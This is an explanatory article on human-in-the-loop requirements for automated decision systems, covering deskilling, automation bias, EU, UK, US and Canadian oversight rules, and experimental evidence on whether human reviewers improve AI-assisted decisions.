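# Human-in-the-loop requirements and periodic testing of human skill

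## What is a human in the loop, and why might that person lose the needed skill?

A human in the loop is a person who must approve an automated system's decisions or actions, or who can change or stop them. A hospital radiologist is a typical example. When a head scan arrives from the emergency department, software searches it for fresh bleeding, highlights suspicious regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. The radiologist looks at the images, corrects the report where necessary and signs it, and no result counts without that signature. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) discuss a very similar case in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and list a missed finding, a late diagnosis and unnecessary treatment as things that can go wrong.

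Airlines, courts, benefit offices and software firms rely on similar arrangements, and some laws now require them. The signature protects the patient only if the radiologist would notice if the software were wrong. Radiologists learn to notice such errors by reading many scans, and the software now does part of the reading.

### Approving, intervening and reviewing afterwards

"Human in the loop" has a wider and a narrower sense. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term as anyone who takes part in a particular decision that also involves an algorithm. If an employer's software rejects job applicants and nobody looks at the rejections, people are "off" the loop, but anyone who can change or approve an individual rejection is in it. The three legal scholars chose this definition because regulators often assume it, but consider its focus on one person and one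 decision too narrow for good regulation.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, make a finer distinction based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no result comes out, the person is a gate, and Baum and Laux use "human in the loop" only for this case. If the result takes effect unless someone steps in, the person is a switch, or a human "on" the loop. A radiologist whose signature releases each report is a gate. She would be a switch if reports went straight to the ward while she watched a screen and could stop one. The two arrangements may look alike in daily use, but her absence stops reports only if they need her signature.

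A person may also review results only after they have taken effect, for instance in a weekly audit. This reviewer can change how the system handles later decisions, but not the decisions under review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this person as "over" the loop and says the arrangement can handle very large numbers of decisions but detects harm to individuals late. In its broad sense, "human in the loop" covers the approver and the supervisor with a veto, but not the later auditor.

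Placing a person in the loop does not guarantee oversight. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without exercising judgement oversees nothing, even though the process requires their approval. A well-prepared supervisor with a veto may give better protection than an inattentive approver.

### Catching errors, taking over and answering for the outcome

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons organisations put people in the loop, including respecting the dignity of those affected, slowing decisions down and preserving jobs. Skill matters most when the person must catch errors, take over if the system fails, or answer for the outcome.

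To catch errors, a radiologist has to tell sound results from unsound ones. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a detection problem in which the relevant cues must be available and the person must notice them and interpret them correctly. This takes medical knowledge and some knowledge of how the particular software tends to fail. Facts about the patient can matter just as much. Crootof and colleagues imagine a program that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the hospital can give a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can correct an estimate that would be right for most other people.

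Taking over from the software is a different kind of work. If the software goes down during a night shift, the radiologist has to search unmarked images at a reasonable speed while patients wait. She needs the full skill of reading scans, and she also needs to know which scans the software had already processed and which patients are most urgent. Gaube and colleagues treat this awareness of the situation as a condition of any safe handover.

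The person who answers for the outcome needs understanding and authority. They should be able to explain the decision to a patient or a court, and should have had a real chance to change it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a manager who is responsible for a system but can neither understand nor alter it. Crootof and colleagues add that an explanation from someone who does not understand the basis of a recommendation is little more than a rationalisation after the event. Responsibility can also be given to a person who had no chance to act differently. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen known cases in which Tesla's Autopilot switched off less than one second before a crash, which left the driver formally in control.

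The three jobs overlap, but being good at one does not guarantee being good at another. A veteran radiologist who has never seen the software fail may be excellent at taking over from it but mediocre at catching its mistakes. Taking over depends almost entirely on unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the automated aid switched off. Catching errors also depends heavily on it. Unaided performance probably matters least for answering for the outcome, where authority and information matter more.

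### Bainbridge's argument

The concern that automation wears these skills away is more than forty years old. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial process plants but includes some examples from the flight deck.

She argues that a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining tasks are to check that the automatic system works properly and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it does not.

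An operator needs manual skill to take over a process. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, he makes few adjustments and the output settles quickly, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has spent his time monitoring may have become a novice again. He will also struggle to tell whether a swing in the output comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction. He needs more skill than usual when he takes over, because something has probably gone wrong with the process.

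Diagnostic skill depends on practice too. People recall knowledge easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge argued that operators build up a working knowledge of a process only by acting on it and seeing the result. They understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. The supervisors of automated plants in her day had once run such plants by hand, and there was concern that the new systems depended on the skills they had gained that way. She concluded that later operators, who would never have done the manual work, could not be expected to have the same skills. If she was right, a good safety record in the first years after automation is weak evidence of how safe a plant will be after those supervisors retire.

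Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance research indicating that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but somebody must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also called it "an impossible task" for operators to judge whether the computer is doing the job well enough, when it was installed because it does the job better than they do.

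Some operators resisted. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if that was impossible, practice on a simulator. She ended her discussion of training with what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training because they seldom need anyone to step in.

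*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page paper based on a modest number of studies, and not all of it applies to the radiologist. She still looks at every scan, so she gets more practice than an operator watching a steady control panel, though software has already marked the images she reads. "Impossible task" also seems too strong a description of her position. Given enough time, she can examine the same images and form her own view, whereas no operator can redo a control computer's calculations as they happen. Bainbridge's point about lost practice applies better, though she noted that operators stay experienced where they deal with frequent alarms. Skill is therefore most at risk where the software is nearly always right.

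### Deferring, losing track and losing competence

One reason a radiologist may sign a wrong report is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid when it is wrong, or to miss what it fails to flag. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment from the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy dropped significantly at every level of experience, even among the more experienced radiologists, who presumably knew how to read a mammogram.

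The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when a person who has been watching a system loses track of the situation and so takes over slowly or poorly. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a supervisor who must step in suddenly has no time to do this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the same problem among people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long chains of actions largely on their own. An agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than its user can review them, and the user, who has to approve one step after another, gradually stops paying close attention. This can happen to skilled programmers as well as beginners.

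In other cases the person lacks the skill itself. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the work from the start, as Bainbridge foresaw for later generations of operators. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, apply both terms to medical training and add "mis-skilling" for a flawed skill that passes for real learning. They mention a second-year resident who had a flawless AI-generated note but struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. Though only an anecdote, this shows how good assisted work can hide a gap in skill. Some evidence also points to a decline in skill among practising doctors, such as a colonoscopy study that Gan and Gan (2026) discuss in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*.

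Gan and Gan distinguish between the reviewer who defers to the aid, the expert who has not followed the current situation, and the reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. An unaided test, in which people work through fresh cases with the aid switched off, can detect lost competence. It will not reveal deference, because there is no aid to defer to, so a radiologist with a strong automation bias may score very well. It also will not reliably identify someone who loses track during live work, since a test normally presents a complete case and allows time to study it. Having the person take over without warning in the middle of a simulated task would be a more suitable test of that problem.

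An examiner has to test people with the aid on to detect deference. Gan and Gan propose scoring people with the aid, the same people without it, and the aid by itself. If the person and the aid each do well alone but do worse together than those scores predict, deference is one likely explanation, though the person and the aid may also be relying on overlapping evidence. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. A supervisor who misses an error may have been tired, may have trusted the agent too much, or may no longer be able to recognise that kind of error. A recent unaided score on similar cases helps distinguish these causes.

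A single unaided test also cannot distinguish deskilling from never-skilling, because both produce a low score. Earlier results can separate them, since only a deskilled radiologist would once have scored well. The proposal under study is to test people at intervals on the task itself, without the technology, and those who fall short would retrain. Gan and Gan's version also sets a minimum amount of regular unaided work, and reviewers who drop below it would return under supervision.

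## What do laws and policies require of the person in the loop?

Laws that require a person in the loop mostly concern that person's competence and authority when they start the role. Fewer require anyone to maintain that competence. None of the main general rules on automated decisions in the European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States requires proof that the person can still do the task without the automated aid. Reactor operators and airline pilots must take repeated tests, but under the separate rules of their professions.

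### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, though many of its duties start later. Its oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, score borrowers or help doctors diagnose patients. Some duties apply to the provider, the company that develops the system, and others to the deployer, the organisation that uses it. For the radiologist's software, the provider is the vendor and the deployer is the hospital.

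Article 14 governs how the provider builds the system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The design must let them understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. It must also let them disregard or reverse a result and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives the provider some room to decide how much oversight a particular system needs.

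The article does not require a person to approve every result. Software that sent reports straight to the ward could comply if a radiologist could monitor it and intervene. In a non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that a person validate each action in most high-risk uses, even when there are many actions to validate. The Act requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this rule if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

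Article 14 mostly expects people to understand the software. A radiologist could learn the software's limits from a manual and a short course and still be unable to find a small bleed on an unmarked scan. The requirement to detect anomalies comes closer to covering her medical skill, but the article does not mention skill in the underlying task.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must give them the necessary support. This duty can plausibly be read as continuing for as long as the person does the job, in which case a hospital would break it by keeping a radiologist in the role after she had lost her skill. But the article sets no interval, test or pass mark, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff.

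A provider could impose a stricter duty on deployers, who must follow its instructions for use. Article 14 lets the provider specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If a provider's instructions required regular unaided reading sessions, hospitals using the product would arguably have to hold them, but few providers have a commercial reason to add such a requirement.

Some deployers must also describe their oversight arrangements before they first use a system, as part of an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. Article 27 applies this duty to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They must update the assessment when part of it goes out of date. A reviewer's loss of skill might require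 an update, but the deployer would first have to detect it.

### Later dates and a weaker literacy duty

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and some national authorities were not ready. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the EU postponed the high-risk duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

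Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties apply to systems already on the market only after a substantial modification, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The regulation's preamble extends the exemption to new units of a model already on the market. A private clinic could therefore install scan-reading software in 2029 without being subject to Articles 14 and 26, provided the vendor had lawfully sold the same design before August 2028 and had not significantly changed it.

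The regulation did not change the wording of either article, but it allows the Commission to limit Article 14 for products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify the products and conditions by 2 August 2027. This power does not extend to Article 26, so a hospital would still have to choose competent people even if the Commission reduced the vendor's design duties.

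Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies, but the amendment weakened it. From February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff, according to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026). Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any specific level in any individual.

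The Commission had wanted to remove the duty on firms and have public authorities promote AI literacy instead. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that this would save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half the savings it expected from the whole package of amendments. The EU's data protection authorities opposed the change, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the original duty. The final version is a compromise. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in its *AI literacy* guidance that firms need no certificate or standard course, but it recommends records and refresher training. It also warns that poor literacy may breach the duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm.

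This change matters less for the radiologist than it first appears. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its risks, so her hospital could have fully met the original standard even as she forgot how to read a scan without AI help.

### When adding a person removes a legal restriction

The AI Act requires human oversight of risky systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, instead gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person's involvement can therefore take a decision outside the article. An organisation may still fully automate a decision with such effects if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the individual explicitly consents.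 In cases of contract or consent, the individual can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

This gives organisations a reason to add someone who merely clicks "approve". Europe's data protection authorities tried to prevent that in guidelines they revised in 2018, which say that the reviewer's involvement must be meaningful. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines do not specify how an organisation should check that competence or whether it should check it again later.

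The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, people would lose protection whenever one company calculated the score and another formally made the decision.

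After SCHUFA, a bank cannot rely on a loan officer's signature alone to take the process outside Article 22. It also matters how much the score determines the outcome, which is hard to measure. If loan officers depart from the score in only one case in a hundred, they may be deferring to it, or the score may be good. The override rate cannot show which is true without an independent check of the cases where they followed the score.

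Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, and Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that they would weaken the article. She works for European Digital Rights, a campaign group, and objects that a company could justify full automation by designing its service to depend on it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October. Talks with the Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so the existing article remains in force.

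Britain has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The definition does not mention the reviewer's competence. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act permits more fully automated decisions than before, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision can still ask for human intervention.

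California's privacy regulator defines human involvement more concretely in rules that took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the duties that apply to those decisions. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it and any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. These conditions apply to the actual decision, so someone who has forgotten how to interpret the output no longer qualifies. But a business does not have to test its reviewers, and a regulator looking at an approved application would struggle to tell whether the reviewer had analysed anything.

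### Rules for governments and armed forces

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale. Systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, but at the upper two, people must intervene at defined points and a person must make the final decision. Training requirements also increase with the impact level. At the second level staff must have documentation about the system, at the third they must complete training courses, and at the fourth the courses must recur and the department must be able to verify completion.

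The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to US federal agencies in April 2025. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. A system can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding a nominal reviewer does not exempt it. Agencies must provide suitable human oversight of these systems and adequately train and assess the people who operate them. Each agency largely decides what the assessment contains, and its chief AI officer can waive requirements in particular cases.

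US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve every strike, though people often say it does. A commander might instead exercise judgment when deciding to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets. The directive also requires realistic testing of the weapon, and training that helps operators and commanders understand its limits.

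Only some of these texts deal with competence after the first day.

| Text | Competence at appointment | Competence over time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required, but undefined | Arguably implied; no interval or test |
| GDPR Article 22 | Guidelines call for a competent reviewer | Must be present at each decision; no check |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not mentioned in the definition | Not mentioned in the definition |
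| California rules | Reviewer must know how to interpret the output | Must be present at each decision; no check |
| Canadian directive | Training at the higher impact levels | Recurring courses at the highest level |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Training and assessment | Largely left to each agency |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Training in the weapon's functions and limits | Periodic review of the training |

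Canada comes closest to requiring officials to stay competent. But a department only has to show that an official attended the training course, which is much easier than showing that she could decide a difficult immigration case without the system's recommendation.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Most of these rules fix the person's role in advance, but a pilot program in Utah reduces it in stages. Since October 2026 the state has allowed software from Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews decisions after they are made, and after that checks a weekly sample.

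In Baum and Laux's terms, the physician begins as a gate. After the hundredth patient, the physician can still correct a treatment but can no longer stop a prescription before it goes out. The argument for loosening the check is that the early patients provide evidence about the software. If the physician finds no serious error in 100 independent cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without a serious error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be a poor basis for releasing a drug with dangerous side effects.

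The calculation also assumes that the physician catches every error. If she misses half of them, finding none in 100 patients is still compatible with an error rate of about 6%. The evidence for relaxing supervision therefore depends on her ability to catch errors, but the stages specify only how much she checks and rely on medical licensing to ensure her skill. Loss of practice is probably a minor concern here, because doctors see plenty of acne elsewhere. It would matter more if a state used the same stages for a condition that doctors then rarely treated themselves.

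### Testing whether oversight works

To show compliance with Article 14 or 26, a deployer needs some way to measure the overseer's competence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments on overseers. An auditor with a checklist might ask whether someone has warned the overseer about automation bias, whether she has had adequate training and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are cheap and resemble existing product audits, but a hospital could tick all three boxes for a radiologist who has not caught a software error in two years.

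In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and corrected the results accurately. Researchers could also compare working arrangements, such as two ways of explaining the software's output. This method provides direct evidence, but Langer and colleagues point out that it requires people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and often more than one study. The results may not apply to other workplaces, and small firms would find the method hardest to afford.

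Their suggested compromise is to start with a checklist and run an experiment where the answers are not clear enough. This would save money, but it could miss cases that need an experiment, because a checklist can give a clear answer to an unimportant question. "Has she had training?" is easy to answer, but the answer is little evidence of whether she can spot a bleed. It would be safer to require experiments wherever a missed error could seriously injure someone, even when the checklist answers are clear.

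Some jobs also have no agreed correct answers to test people against. Examiners can score a radiologist because a later scan or an operation can often confirm whether a patient had a haemorrhage. Someone overseeing hiring software is harder to score, because no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so it is less clear which recommendations were unfair. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards. Setting the pass mark before the test would at least make that harder.

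AESIA's guide suggests a practical form of the experiment, in which providers build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see who catches them. In one example, software for an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to recognise the mistake, mark it and enter the correct dose. The agency restricts these planted errors to test environments because they could harm a patient in live use. That precaution is sensible, but doctors who know they are in a test may be more alert than they are in ordinary work.

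All these tests keep the software switched on, so they do not show how a radiologist would cope if the software failed. The experiment could include a second session with it off. The Act's current wording does not require one, but the phrase "necessary competence" in Article 26 seems broad enough for a regulator to expect it where the hospital relies on the radiologist to take over.

How often to repeat a test is also unsettled. Langer and colleagues mention that tests could be repeated after software updates or changes of staff. Tests held only on those occasions would miss a skill that fades slowly while the same radiologist works with the same software. Interface, a European think tank, proposes a documented competence assessment for everyone who oversees a high-risk system, with a review at least once a year and whenever the system changes. The assessment would test whether people can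 monitor the system, recognise malfunctions and know when to override it, not how well they work without it. Interface also advises against introducing certificates for now. A review it cites found that the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public, and that researchers had tested few of them beyond basic validity.

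## Does putting a person in the loop improve decisions?

In experiments, people generally decide better with an AI's help than without it, but when the AI is better than the person, giving the person the final say tends to produce worse results than letting the AI decide alone. Lawmakers who require human oversight usually assume instead that a competent person will improve on the system's decisions.

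### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Some experiments tested doctors, others students or paid online workers. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

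To compare such different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64. But they scored 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, people or AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39 lower.

A hospital considering software for its radiologists needs the first comparison, because it wants to know whether they will read scans better with the software. A regulator who requires a radiologist to check the software needs to know whether the software does better with the radiologist than alone, and the gain of 0.64 is not evidence that it does.

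The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. One set of experiments shows this contrast using the same interface and equally accurate AI systems for each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

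Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust the AI or themselves. This is a hypothesis, since the experiments did not vary people's skill while holding the task constant. If it is right, a reviewer who loses skill at the task also loses some of her ability to decide when to override the system.

Explanations and confidence levels, which designers often add to help reviewers, made no significant difference to the results, but the type of task did. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, but may have gained on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

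### Trials with newer AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and the loss may have been disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 in the same meta-analysis showed no overall effect.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) again found a loss in *AutoAnalysis*, a larger analysis that covered only generative AI and drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced that loss to 0.20.

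The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the analysis. The analysts checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check further samples. That model found no wrong figures in the extracted data, but a sample of 30 could easily miss occasional errors.

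Individual trials indicate why people add less than they could. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked 70 US clinicians to diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its reasoning with theirs and criticised both. Clinicians averaged 75% with conventional resources alone, 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they answered before seeing its opinion. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. In an earlier trial with the same cases, an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' results, so the way people and AI work together seems to matter.

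The order of work also affected the AI's analysis. In the cases the researchers sampled, the analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI's agreement with a diagnosis is therefore weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct if the AI has already seen it.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested 101 US physicians on cases based on real questions from general doctors to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' treatment plans, but they still scored below leading AI models working alone. Those who consulted the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and they often left out appropriate steps it had recommended. Adding all its recommendations to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than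 either the physicians or the AI achieved, so the physicians had thought of useful things that the AI had missed. The scoring may have somewhat favoured the longer combined plans because most of the severe errors on these cases were omissions, though it also penalised inappropriate steps.

According to Medical Economics, some doctors go further in a recent essay in the medical journal JAMA, arguing that AI alone may come to provide better care than physicians who use AI, at least in some parts of medicine. The pooled results support this for tasks on which the AI is clearly stronger, but not where doctors still know something that the AI does not, as they apparently did in the trial by Wu and colleagues.

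### When experts receive wrong advice

An average score can hide what people do when the system is wrong, which is when a reviewer matters most. The mammography experiment that the European Data Protection Supervisor cites was designed to measure this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed the radiologists a suggested rating for each image, supposedly from an AI, and had them rate the image on the standard scale for breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

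| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures do not apply directly to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice rather than how they use a real product. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may exist because right suggestions raised scores above what the radiologists would have managed alone.

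In a smaller experiment on brain scans, the AI's false alarms swayed inexperienced readers but had no measurable effect on very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, with and without AI. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% to 23%, while the share among very experienced readers stayed at 63%. With only 30 ratings in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

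Similar problems occur with language models, even among doctors who know the risks. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians were given unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9% on average. The other half were given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%. About 70% of the physicians consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

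This is relevant to the AI literacy duty in the EU's AI Act. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unknown whether the training helped, but it did not make the physicians reliable at catching errors.

Citations can make wrong AI advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer and the documents it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought at least one cited document supported the AI's answer, compared with 2 of 25 if they thought none did.

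The numbers are small, and a physician who was already wavering may have judged the citations more generously. Still, the study shows that citations, which are meant to help readers check an answer, can make a wrong answer look as if it has already been checked. The reported figures also imply that the AI alone was right on about 87% of the questions that three physicians rated, so here too the physicians probably scored lower with the AI than it would have alone.

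A reviewer can also recognise the right answer and fail to act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors classified breast images and then chose what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate, an error that a test of classification alone would not have detected.

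Other researchers have found much less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made harmful errors by adopting wrong AI advice in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, and the pathologists made harmful errors in one in ten of those. The low total therefore reflects the AI's accuracy more than the pathologists' vigilance.

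*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also found that experts fairly rarely dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice. When estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, they did so in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. But correct advice fixed their mistakes in only 29, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Under time pressure, the experts did not give in to wrong advice more often, but their estimates were further off when they did.

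### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms in government, used findings like these to argue against oversight policies. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, such as judging the quality of an algorithm's advice and overriding it when it is wrong. As a result, he argued, the policies give the public a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems.

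In Green's view, having an official make the final decision can make a bad system seem acceptable. Suppose a welfare office buys software that wrongly flags many honest claimants as fraudulent. If critics complain, the office can reply that an official makes every final decision, and the vendor can say that its product only gives advice. Neither has to correct the software, and the official may lack the time or evidence to notice its mistakes.

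He proposes shifting the burden of proof to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as intended. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. An agency that could not show that its reviewers catch errors could not cite them as a safeguard.

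The reviewer may also take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this role to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

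One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the early blame nevertheless fell on the operators. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public discussion centred on the pilots' mistakes, although automation had left them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

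The radiologist is in a similar position if her hospital gives her too many scans to read carefully and she signs a report with a missed bleed. Testing her skill could make this worse, because a recent pass would help the hospital argue that she was competent and therefore at fault, unless the hospital also had to record how many scans she was reading and how much time she had for each.

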